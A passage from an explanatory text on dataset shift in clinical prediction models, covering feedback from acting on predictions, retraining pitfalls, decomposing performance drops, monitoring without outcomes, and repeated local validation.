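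- Changes to the search engine. If Google starts to suggest flu-related searches to its users, the counts rise even though neither people's health nor their worries have changed. This resembles the new record software at the Boston hospital, because the process that produces the inputs is different.

Each of these causes would produce a different pattern of errors. Overfitting is a fixed flaw, so its effects should have appeared in the first season after release and need not have grown worse. Errors due to the news should rise and fall with press coverage. Errors due to the search engine should begin when Google changed it, though only Google has a full record of those dates. The steady deterioration is evidence against overfitting as the whole explanation, but it does not distinguish between changes in what people searched for and changes in what Google suggested to them. The two can also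 reinforce each other, since a search engine that bases its suggestions on popular searches will suggest one group's searches to everyone else.

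## When using the model changes the data

Google's search suggestions may have altered the searches that Google Flu Trends counted. A clinical model can alter its own data more directly, because doctors act on its predictions. If the model correctly warns that a patient will deteriorate without treatment, and treatment prevents this, the hospital records that the patient did not deteriorate. The hospital later uses that record as the outcome y when it judges or retrains the model, so the correct warning counts as a false alarm.

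Validation on data from before release cannot measure this effect, because nobody had yet acted on the model's predictions. A silent run on live data cannot measure it either, because staff do not see the scores.

### Correct warnings that look like false alarms

Suppose a model flags 100 of every 1,000 patients, and 40 of the 100 would deteriorate without treatment. It misses another 20 who deteriorate. Once the model is deployed, doctors treat all 100 flagged patients and prevent deterioration in 20 of the 40.

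| Per 1,000 patients | Nobody acts on the alarm | Doctors treat every flagged patient |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged, and stay well | 60 | 80 |
| Not flagged, and deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Every measure gets worse, although the model flags the same patients as before and a third fewer hospital patients deteriorate. If the treatment had prevented all 40 cases, positive predictive value and sensitivity would both have fallen to zero. Of the 80 flagged patients who stayed well, treatment prevented deterioration in 20, and the other 60 would have stayed well without it. Reading their records would not help much, because nothing in them separates the two groups.

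Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also influence whether an outcome is recorded. Wong and colleagues inferred suspected infections from cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both could cause a case of sepsis to be recorded when it otherwise would not have been.

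### Whether this is dataset shift

The example meets the statistical definition of dataset shift. The inputs have the same distribution as before, but a flagged patient's probability of deterioration has fallen from 40% to 20%, which is concept shift. Deterioration has also become rarer overall, but this is not prior-probability shift, which would have left sensitivity at 67%.

The clinical definition also requires the system to underperform because of the mismatch. The model underperforms if performance means agreement with recorded outcomes, but it succeeds if performance means fewer patients deteriorating, which is what the hospital bought it to achieve.

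Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, prove that deployment can create concept shift without any change in the patients. Let t(x) be the probability that a patient with inputs x receives treatment, r₀(x) the risk without treatment and r₁(x) the risk with it. Then

P(y = 1 | x) = [1 − t(x)] × r₀(x) + t(x) × r₁(x).

If the patients and their response to treatment stay the same, only t(x) can change, and the risk changes by

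[t_after(x) − t_before(x)] × [r₁(x) − r₀(x)].

For flagged patients in the example, t rises from 0 to 1 and treatment lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, so the recorded risk falls by 20 points. The change is zero only if the model does not affect treatment or treatment does not affect the outcome. When unrecorded factors also influence treatment and outcome, the same formula holds for each combination of those factors, and the changes could cancel out on average. A new treatment guideline could change t(x) in the same way, so a hospital that finds concept shift after release cannot assume that the model caused it.

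Mishler and Dalmasso also simulated loan applications, in which a loan multiplied an applicant's odds of becoming a homeowner by ten. One of their models predicted home ownership from a random number unrelated to the applicant. When lenders approved more loans for applicants in one group with high scores from this model, more of those applicants bought homes, and the model became more accurate for that group even though its predictions were still random.

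### When the distribution depends on the model

Earlier sections treated Q as a fixed distribution that the model meets after release. Perdomo and colleagues call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict, and write the deployment distribution as a function of the model. In the notation used here, Q becomes Q(f), and the loss that matters after release, the *performative risk*, is

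R_Q(f)(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) is a random draw from Q(f).

A hospital can't fairly compare its current model with a new candidate on last month's records, because using the current model helped shape the distribution those records came from. Using the candidate would produce a different distribution.

A model f is at a *stable point* if no other model has a lower expected loss under Q(f), the distribution that f produces, so retraining on new data would return the same model. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, explain why this may not be desirable. They imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors who treat in proportion to predicted risk.

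Suppose doctors increase treatment in proportion to predicted risk, reaching full strength at 60%. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% receives five-sixths of the full treatment, which lowers the risk to about 17%. A model retrained on such patients predicts 17%, so doctors treat less and the risk rises to 39%. Further retraining gives predictions of 24%, then 34%, which settle at 30%. That prediction is perfectly calibrated, but the patient receives half the treatment and faces three times the 10% risk that full treatment would leave.

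Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function has a suitable shape and the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model. Otherwise, it may never converge. If doctors in the example gave full treatment whenever the predicted risk was 20% or higher, the predictions would alternate between 10% and 30% indefinitely.

A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk either. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a coin becomes more likely to land heads when the model predicts heads more confidently. In one setting, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which matches how often the coin lands heads. A model that predicts 83% has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), although the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable, and this lowers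 the error by more than the exaggeration raises it. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable models can be far from optimal by this measure, and develop methods for minimising performative risk directly. In medicine, even the minimum might not be a good target, since an outcome can become more predictable without becoming better for the patient.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proved that retraining can converge even when predictions strongly influence outcomes, provided that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. The method adds a penalty δ that shrinks every prediction by a factor of 1 + δ. With δ = 2, the alternating predictions in the example would settle at 10%, but patients given that prediction would have a 30% risk. The penalty therefore stabilises the predictions but leaves them miscalibrated. Hardt shows how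 to correct the miscalibration after two rounds of retraining, as long as the strength of the feedback is constant. If the patients are also changing for other reasons, two rounds are not enough to separate the model's influence from the rest of the shift.

### Retraining on altered outcomes

Retraining is the usual remedy for concept shift, but it can undo a model's benefit when the model caused the shift. If the hospital with the deterioration alarm retrains on its new records, the model will learn that flagged patients have a 20% risk. With an alarm threshold of 30%, it will stop flagging such patients, doctors will stop treating them, and the number who deteriorate will return to 40.

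Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the opposite loop, in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, a doctor believes the prediction and offers only palliative care, and the patient dies. They used 31,269 intensive-care records from MIMIC-IV, in about 10% of which the patient died, and set the model's initial false positive rate at 20%. Whenever the model predicted death for a patient who had survived, they changed the recorded outcome to death before retraining the model on that record.

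With logistic regression on records in random order, the false positive rate kept rising with each update while AUROC remained stable. The altered outcomes moved the alarm threshold towards healthier patients but hardly changed the order of the scores. They did affect AUROC in a test of random forests on records in date order. Yearly retraining improved AUROC when the outcomes were correct, but with the altered outcomes, the retrained model had a lower AUROC than a model trained on data from 1996–1997 and never updated.

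The best way to retrain also depended on the cause of the shift. Nestor and colleagues found that models recovered fastest from the hospital's change of record software when they were retrained on only the latest year of data. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, this was one of the worst methods because the latest records contained the largest number of outcomes altered by the model's use. Retraining worked best when the new data excluded every patient the model had flagged. The false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors followed only some of the predictions. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis because the main experiments assumed that every patient wrongly predicted to die did die.

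In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues assumed instead that treatment helps. Their simulation used 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston, and varied how often doctors followed the models and how well the treatment worked. If a severely ill patient survives because of a warning, the record links severe illness with survival, and a model later trained on such records underestimates the risk to similar patients.

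| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model that predicts death, once | Specificity 9% to 39% lower |
| Building a model that predicts death after a kidney-injury model is already in use | Specificity 8% to 15% lower |
| Using both models at the same time | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

The specificity figures are for a fixed sensitivity of 90%. The second scenario is the hardest for a hospital to notice, because the developers of the new model may not know that an older one has influenced their data. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that the researchers advise hospitals to track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

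Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. Both simulations used real records but relied on assumptions about how doctors would respond, so they show how much damage feedback could do, not how much it has done in any hospital. The wide ranges in the table partly reflect this uncertainty.

### Harmful models that still look accurate

A useful model can look worse after release. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove that a harmful model can keep a steady or rising AUROC, which may falsely reassure a hospital. In their main example, a cancer centre wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy because of the side effects. It uses a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best prognosis, those with slow-growing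 tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast ones survive six months. Under the new policy, patients with fast tumours don't receive it, and only 20 of them survive that long. Although 20 fewer patients survive, AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more. The deterioration alarm, which spared 20 patients, also ended with an AUROC of 0.71.

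The hospital can interpret a change in AUROC only if it knows which patients it treated before and which it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive this for a model with one yes-or-no input, assuming the mix of patients stays the same.

| Treated before release | Treated after release | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
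| Nobody | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |

In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1, even when the treatment helped patients on average. They did not need to assume that the treatment's effect varied greatly between patients.

They also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after release has not improved treatment decisions. If 40% of flagged patients deteriorated before release, and 40% still do after doctors begin to treat them, the treatment has prevented nothing. A hospital therefore cannot expect its model both to stay calibrated and to help prevent the outcome it predicts.

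These proofs assume that the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. Most hospitals already treated some patients on a doctor's judgement, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to later work. The table is therefore more useful as a warning against relying on AUROC than as a test a hospital could apply to its own model.

### Ways to measure or avoid the feedback

*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should evaluate a clinical model by its effect on patients' outcomes, as they would a treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, which randomly assigns doctors or other carers to work with or without access to the model. The difference in outcomes between patients whose carers have access and those whose carers don't measures the model's effect, even if its AUROC changes. Comparing outcomes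 before and after release is easier but less reliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

The main objections to a trial are practical. A trial would need about 1,900 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the fall in deterioration from 6% to 4% in the earlier example, and more to allow for similarities between patients of the same doctor. The supplier may also update the model before the trial ends. Patients in the control group go without the model, although this is easier to justify while nobody knows whether it helps. Randomising individual recommendations is harder to defend. Adam and colleagues say clinics would not accept it, because similar patients could receive inconsistent predictions and doctors would lose trust in the model.

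Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a *holdout set*, a random group of patients for whom the hospital calculates no risk score. Doctors care for these patients as they would without the model, which may include treatment. The hospital then retrains the model on these patients' records alone. It can't simply use patients who received a score but no treatment, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

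The researchers tested their method for choosing the size of the holdout set on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. A larger holdout set makes the new model more accurate but denies more women the benefit of the score. In the deterioration example, estimating the 40% risk to within ten percentage points would take about 92 flagged patients in the holdout set. About 18 of them would deteriorate because they were held out.

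Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that holding patients out "appears ethically tenuous", but argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be worse, because every patient then receives inaccurate scores. Under their assumptions, the total cost grows with the number of patients to the power of two-thirds, so a population eight times as large has four times the cost. The argument is strongest for a large health system with a model that needs regular updates. The objection remains that the patients held out are disadvantaged while later patients benefit. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, notes that regulatory and clinical constraints can also rule out hold-out groups.

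A third approach is to include treatment in the model and predict r₀(x), the risk without it. As Mishler and Dalmasso point out, this target does not change when doctors treat more or fewer patients. Every patient can still receive a score, but the hospital must know who was treated and must have recorded everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Otherwise, differences that led doctors to treat some patients may be mistaken for effects of treatment. The records must also include some untreated patients of each type. If doctors treat every flagged patient, the new records contain no direct evidence of what would have happened to those patients without treatment, so the estimate has to rely on old data or assumptions.

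The problem is smaller for models that diagnose a condition already present, because treatment given after a scan cannot change what the scan showed. The review describes a monitoring system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. But if the radiologist saw the imaging model's prediction before writing the report, the prediction may have influenced the diagnosis that the hospital uses to check it.

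## Finding the cause of a drop after release

Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs a model that estimates each patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. In its first year of use, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one case. In February 2021 the number jumped, and afterwards it was typically 136. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, traced the jump to an operational change, in which the medical centre began running the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the kinds of patients the model had scored from the start, the number was only 22.

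This was dataset shift by the statistical definition because the model was now scoring different patients, but it did not need to be fixed. The medical centre instead had to decide whether finding one case was worth screening 136 people.

### What to rule out before blaming shift

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. Suppose a hospital checks a model's predictions for 500 patients a month, and the model's true error rate is 12%. In 95% of months, the measured rate will be within 2.8 percentage points of 12%. But over a year of monthly checks, the probability that at least one month will fall outside that range is 46%, even if nothing has changed. If the hospital reacts only to differences of more than three standard deviations, or 4.4 points, that probability drops to about 3%, but the hospital will take longer to notice a real decline.

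Vanderbilt's monitoring of a second model, which predicts readmission within 30 days, shows that a trend can be hard to interpret. For two and a half years the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions varied from month to month with no clear trend, but it may have begun to fall in the last year of data, to March 2022. Davis and colleagues point out that a fall could mean that the model had become less well calibrated or that the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions.

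If chance is an unlikely explanation, the hospital should check that the model is receiving the right data. It can do this without waiting for outcomes, because a broken feed often causes obvious errors, such as an input that is suddenly blank for every patient. To separate faults in the live feed from changes over time, the hospital can extract the same patients' data again later and rerun the model, as the Michigan team did for its *C. difficile* model. Running the model on stored cases with known scores will show whether the supplier has changed it.

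The published result may also have overstated the model's performance. This is more likely if the model has performed poorly since its first week than if it did well for a year and then declined. Testing the model on fresh records from the development period measures the adaptivity gap described earlier, and the rest of the drop is the distribution gap. If staff act on the model's predictions, part of the distribution gap may come from treatment that prevented the predicted outcomes.

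The order of these checks matters because analysts looking for dataset shift assume that the records are accurate. If a faulty program has corrupted an input, they will mistake the corruption for a change in the patients or their disease.

### Dividing the gap between inputs and outcomes

Let r_P(x) be the model's expected loss for patients with inputs x in the development data, and r_Q(x) its expected loss for patients with the same inputs in deployment. Write E_P and E_Q for averages over the inputs in each population. Adding and subtracting E_Q[r_P(x)] divides the distribution gap in two:

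R_Q − R_P = {E_Q[r_P(x)] − E_P[r_P(x)]} + E_Q[r_Q(x) − r_P(x)].

The part in curly brackets is the effect of a change in the mix of inputs, with the expected loss for each kind of patient held at its old value. The rest is the effect of a change in outcomes among patients with the same inputs.

Suppose both kinds of change affect the fever alert described earlier at once. The number of patients with a fever rises from 200 to 400 per 1,000, and the share of them who develop sepsis falls from 30% to 10%. The risk of sepsis without a fever stays at 2.5%.

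| What has changed | Patients with fever, per 1,000 | Sepsis among them | False alarms | Missed cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 30% | 140 | 20 | 16% |
| Inputs only | 400 | 30% | 280 | 15 | 29.5% |
| Outcomes only | 200 | 10% | 180 | 20 | 20% |
| Both | 400 | 10% | 360 | 15 | 37.5% |

The error rate has risen by 21.5 points. Changing the inputs first, as in the equation above, attributes 13.5 points to inputs and 8 to outcomes. Changing the outcomes first attributes 17.5 points to inputs and 4 to outcomes.

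The two answers differ by four points because some errors occur only when both changes happen together. In every 1,000 patients, 200 more have a fever than before, and the alert's error rate for patients with a fever is 20 points higher, which makes 40 extra errors. The calculation attributes these errors to whichever change it applies second. One could split them equally, giving 15.5 points to inputs and 6 to outcomes, but the equal split would be a convention rather than a measurement.

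Either order attributes most of the rise to inputs, so the choice of order hardly affects what the hospital should do here. The order would matter more if the two parts of the rise were close in size, so a hospital comparing two published analyses should check that both made the changes in the same order.

### Comparing losses on shared inputs

The equation requires r_P(x) for every new patient, but no such loss exists for patients unlike any in the development data, such as the infants in the earlier example. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the problem by comparing the two losses only on inputs that both populations share. With p(x) and q(x) for how common inputs x are in development and deployment, they define a shared distribution S in which the frequency of x is proportional to

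p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

This is zero for any kind of patient missing from either population, and large for those who are common in both. The distribution gap then has three parts:

R_Q − R_P = {E_S[r_P(x)] − E_P[r_P(x)]} + E_S[r_Q(x) − r_P(x)] + {E_Q[r_Q(x)] − E_S[r_Q(x)]}.

For the fever alert, 28% of patients in the shared distribution have a fever. The error rate on that distribution is 21.4% with the old risks and 27% with the new ones. The original error rate was 16%, so moving to the shared inputs adds 5.4 points, the change in outcomes adds 5.6, and moving from the shared inputs to the new ones adds 10.5. The part due to outcomes lies between the 4 and 8 points that the two-way calculations gave.

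No hospital contains the shared population, so the analyst constructs it by weighting real patients. The analyst pools equal numbers of old and new patients and trains a classifier to predict each patient's population from the inputs. Each old patient's weight is the estimated probability of being new, and each new patient's weight is the estimated probability of being old. In the example, two-thirds of the pooled patients with a fever are new, so the weights are 0.67 for old patients with a fever and 0.33 for new ones. For patients without a fever, the weights are 0.43 for old patients and 0.57 for new ones. After weighting, 28% of each group has a fever, and the two groups' error rates differ by the 5.6 points due to outcomes.

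Cai and colleagues tested the method on 2018 American census data, partly constructing the differences between populations themselves. They trained a model on West Virginia data to predict who had a job, without education as an input. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed a substantial part of the loss in accuracy to a change in how outcomes depended on inputs. Adding education to the West Virginia data produced a model that was 70% accurate in Maryland. A change in a variable missing from the inputs therefore looks like concept shift, and recording that variable may be enough to correct it.

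They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and used it on the general population. Most of the drop in accuracy was in the last part of the equation, which covers inputs that are rare or absent in the development data. Collecting data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When younger people were merely over-represented in the training data, more of the drop was in the first part, which covers familiar cases that have become more common. Reweighting the existing data was enough in this case, and raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

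The method also helped to explain why a technique designed to resist shift had failed on satellite images of land use. The technique, which resembles some that Guo's group tried without success on the Boston records, trains a model on features that look alike in old and new data. It reduced the loss due to changed features but increased the loss due to changed outcomes given those features, so the model did no better overall than one trained in the ordinary way.

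Cai and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two input parts is somewhat arbitrary. The shared distribution is also a choice, and basing it on the smaller of p(x) and q(x) would change the fever alert's outcome part from 5.6 points to 5. A greater limitation in practice is that the method needs outcomes from the deployment period, so a hospital can use it to explain a drop but not to get an early warning.

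### Finding the patients who lose most

An average error rate may not show which patients the change affects. In the example, the fever alert's error rate stayed at 2.5% among patients without a fever and rose from 70% to 90% among those with one. With hundreds of inputs, nobody can check every possible group by hand.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) automates the search with a framework called SHIFT. It divides the loss by changing inputs first, but within groups of patients. The user sets the smallest group to consider and the largest loss to tolerate. The software uses part of the data to find the group that seems to lose most and the rest to test whether the loss is real, with separate tests for inputs and outcomes. If it finds an affected group, it tests whether a change in only one or a few inputs could explain the loss.

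Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model with 27 inputs that predicts unplanned readmissions. The model came from an academic hospital, and its accuracy fell by 6.1% at a hospital serving poorer patients. Changed inputs reduced accuracy by 15.4% for one group, which made up 41.8% of the second hospital's patients. The leading explanation for both the input and the outcome changes was a patient's number of previous emergency department visits. They suspected that this variable's meaning had changed, and found that the two hospitals extracted it differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test for harm from changed inputs was no longer significant.

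A hospital that saw only the 6.1% might have blamed a change in its patients and paid for a new model, when it needed to correct a data-extraction program. However, a non-significant test result does not rule out remaining harm.

In a second test, the researchers took a model that predicts public health insurance coverage in Nebraska and applied it to Louisiana. Updating the model only for the affected group raised its overall AUROC from 0.692 to 0.748. Retraining it for everyone raised AUROC to 0.730 but made predictions worse for some groups. The intervals around 0.748 and 0.730 overlap, so there is only weak evidence that the targeted update was better overall.

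SHIFT can also miss harm. In simulations with 8,000 records from each of two populations, it detected a group affected by changed outcomes in 56% of trials and a group affected by changed inputs in 94%. The second round keeps an input as a possible explanation unless the data rule it out, so a small dataset may leave staff with many candidates to investigate.

### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

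All of these methods start from a known drop, which can take years to measure if outcomes arrive slowly. In the meantime, hospitals can monitor inputs and predictions.

| What the hospital monitors | When it is available | What it can miss | What can cause a needless alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | A changed risk for the same inputs | Changes in inputs the model hardly uses |
| Model outputs | At once | A changed risk for the same inputs, and input changes that cancel out | More high-risk patients whom the model scores correctly |
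| Outcomes | After days to years | Recent changes and small declines | Successful treatment prompted by the model |

The concept shift described earlier, in which a new virus made fever weaker evidence of sepsis, would not show up in the first two rows. The hospital still had 200 patients with a fever per 1,000, and the alert still fired 200 times. No test on the inputs or outputs, however large the sample, would have shown that only one alarm in ten was now correct.

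Tests that don't use outcomes can also flag changes too small to matter. If a group of hospitals with 100,000 patients a month saw the share with a fever rise from 20% to 20.5%, the change would be statistically significant, but if the risks stayed the same, it would add only about a third of a percentage point to the alert's error rate. In a small hospital, a test could easily miss a change large enough to matter.

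Monitoring outcomes alone can miss changes in the data. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) reports that changes in performance were a poor guide to whether the data had changed, in tests that included the arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. AUROC can therefore stay steady while the patients change substantially, which may matter later or already affect a small group. The paper also reports that detecting changes depended heavily on sample size. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, recommends combining early signals from inputs and predicted risks with periodic revalidation on new patients, and checking subgroups separately.

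### What a monitoring system detected in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested monitoring a model without using patients' outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their neural network for sequences predicted death in hospital within two weeks, and they monitored it by comparing the predicted risks of a new group of patients with those of a reference group.

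The detector found shifts related to age and to admission from nursing homes, but none related to sex. It also found a shift when a model trained at community hospitals was used at academic ones, but not in the reverse case. It detected no shift when two hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin tests in 2015, although Finlayson and colleagues use this kind of change as an example of dataset shift. The model may have depended little on troponin, or the effect may not have been visible in its outputs.

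Some of the detected shifts coincided with worse predictions. After one hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The researchers found no shift from the pandemic when they compared whole periods, but they did detect one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used a moving 14-day window. Whether a hospital detects a brief disturbance can therefore depend on the length of the window.

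Subasri and colleagues then simulated updating the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Updates triggered by a detected shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals, and much better than leaving the model unchanged. The reported gain over the unchanged model during the pandemic was 0.44 in AUROC, which is hard to believe. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have had an AUROC of at most 0.56, little better than chance. Yet elsewhere they report AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the model on five groups of diseases.

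The researchers also appear to have chosen the update settings using the same 18 months of data they used to measure the benefit, which would exaggerate the benefit. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than its size. They used only stored records, so they could not test whether the monitoring would work on a live feed with late or missing data.

### Whether a change in the data predicts a drop

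A detector is more useful if the shifts it finds tend to precede worse predictions. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* examined this with 239,246 hospital admissions, of which 2.9% ended in death. The researchers grouped the 12 years by how similar their data were, without using a model, and then by how well each of the yearly models described earlier performed on patients from every year.

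The two groupings nearly matched. The years divided into 2008–2014 and 2015–2019 when grouped by their data, and into 2008–2013 and 2014–2019 when grouped by the sensitivity of one type of model. The agreement was statistically significant for almost every performance measure, and the researchers conclude that changes in the data can be an early sign of changes in performance.

The evidence for an *early* indicator is weak. Both groupings rest on a single break, around the change of diagnosis codes. The significance test treats the 12 years as independent, although neighbouring years resemble one another. The researchers also analysed all the years together in hindsight, so they did not show that a hospital would have received a warning before the predictions worsened. The study does support checking for sudden breaks before training a model on many years of records.

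### Identifying the type of shift without outcomes

If an alarm only detects a difference, the hospital can't tell which remedy to use. In a 2025 conference paper, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish prior-probability shift from covariate shift in medical images without diagnoses for the new patients. The hospital can often recalibrate the predicted risks if disease has become rarer, but the same recalibration can make the predictions worse if a new scanner has changed the images.

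The method compares new images with a reference set that has diagnoses, using the model's outputs and general features of the images. If it finds a difference, it uses the outputs to estimate how common the disease is among the new patients, then resamples the reference set to match. If the image features no longer differ, the method attributes the shift to disease frequency alone. If they still differ, covariate shift is present, and a further comparison of outputs shows whether disease frequency has also changed.

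The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, creating shifts by resampling. In one test, they raised the share of chest X-rays with pneumonia from 4% to 20%. With 500 new images, or 250 examinations for mammograms, the method correctly identified an average of 91% of prior-probability shifts and 87% of covariate shifts. It identified 75% of the cases in which disease frequency and the proportion of women had both changed.

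These results show that the method can separate the kinds of shift it was designed for, but it leaves out concept shift. In the fever alert example, when fevers doubled and sepsis among feverish patients fell to 10%, only 5.5% of all patients had sepsis. Estimating the frequency of sepsis from the 40% with a fever, on the assumption that patients with sepsis and patients without it each look the same as before, would give about 41%. Resampling the reference set to that frequency would give it the same share of fevers as the new patients, so the method would indicate a large rise in sepsis when it had in fact become rarer.

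An image has far more detail than a yes-or-no fever reading, so such a mistake would be easier to notice. But even a detailed image cannot prove that patients with similar images still have the same risk. Roschewitz and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't tell a change of scanner from a change in the patient population. A hospital could use the method to decide what to investigate first, then obtain diagnoses for a sample of new patients before changing the model.

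### What updating can restore

If the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed, a hospital will usually have to update its model. The simplest update is recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks without changing the rest of the model. Refitting re-estimates the whole model from newer data.

*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) screened 4,457 publications and found 15 clinical studies that had tried to correct the effects of change over time. All 11 studies that measured calibration reported that it had deteriorated. Of the 12 that measured how well models ranked patients, only three reported a decline, and all three used data from the same Boston hospital.

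Updating generally preserved calibration but preserved ranking accuracy less reliably, partly because simple recalibration leaves patients in the same order.

Refitting can change how a model ranks cases, but it often improved calibration no more than recalibration did. It did protect ranking accuracy after the Boston hospital changed its record software. One approach in the review tests the possible updates and chooses the simplest that performs about as well as the more complex ones. The choice depends on the amount of new data, the complexity of the model and the severity of the decline. A hospital with few recent cases may do better to adjust one or two parameters than to re-estimate hundreds.

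The review included only studies that had tried a remedy, and researchers are more likely to try one where they expect a decline, so its 11 out of 11 can't be used to estimate how often calibration deteriorates in hospitals. Three first authors also account for eight of the 15 studies, so the evidence is less varied than one might expect from 15 studies.

Updating a model can keep it calibrated only if outcomes arrive soon enough to reflect current risks. In Li and colleagues' five-year predictions of heart disease, the outcomes arrived too late to do so.

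### Repeated local validation and its cost

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues for continued testing. When calibration varies as much as in the paper's COVID-19 example, a good result from another hospital, or from the same hospital three years ago, is weak evidence of how well a model works for current patients. The Epic sepsis model showed that even the alarm threshold has to be set locally.

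Silent running, which means scoring live patients without showing staff the results, is the closest a hospital can come to a fair test before release. A hospital can also run an updated model silently alongside the old one to compare them on the same patients.

The main drawback is the time this takes. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, 33 of whom develop sepsis, and the model catches about 60% of cases. Measuring its sensitivity to within ten percentage points takes 92 cases, or nearly three months. Measuring it to within five points takes about 370 cases, or 11 months, and the patient population may change again in that time. A hospital a fifth the size would need 14 months for even the less precise estimate. If the model works, patients go without its benefit while the hospital collects these cases.

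Smaller organisations may not have enough cases or analysts to do this alone. Davis and colleagues suggest exploring whether these organisations could pool their monitoring through existing networks for exchanging health records. But a pooled result can hide a fault at one hospital, so each would still need to check its own data feed.

Davis and colleagues recommend local monitoring for models that guide individual treatment, because those patients need accurate risk estimates. Models that compare the quality of hospitals need central maintenance. If each hospital recalibrated such a model to its own patients, a hospital with unusually many readmissions would appear average.

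Nobody has settled how often to repeat a validation. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, finds that monitoring is widely recommended but that standards for choosing measures, setting thresholds for action and deciding when to re-evaluate a model remain incomplete. In one of the reviews it covers, 84% of frameworks for introducing medical AI dealt with planning and only 24% with improvement after deployment. A yearly test is easy to schedule, but a model can perform badly after several good years, as in Ji and colleagues' insurance data. A hospital therefore also needs to retest after known changes, such as new laboratory equipment, new record software or a decision to use the model on different patients.

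*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024), which tested detectors on retinal images, says that the European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after release. It adds that an outside auditor would find such monitoring harder because it requires technical knowledge of the product. Davis and colleagues argue that hospitals also have a right and a duty to monitor any model they use, whoever made it.

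A hospital that finds the cause of a drop may still be unable to correct it. Licences for commercial models can forbid local recalibration or retraining, so the hospital can only pause the model or wait for the supplier's next version. Suppliers also face uncertainty because, according to Subasri and colleagues in 2025, regulation did not clearly define which parts of a continually updated clinical system may change after authorisation.
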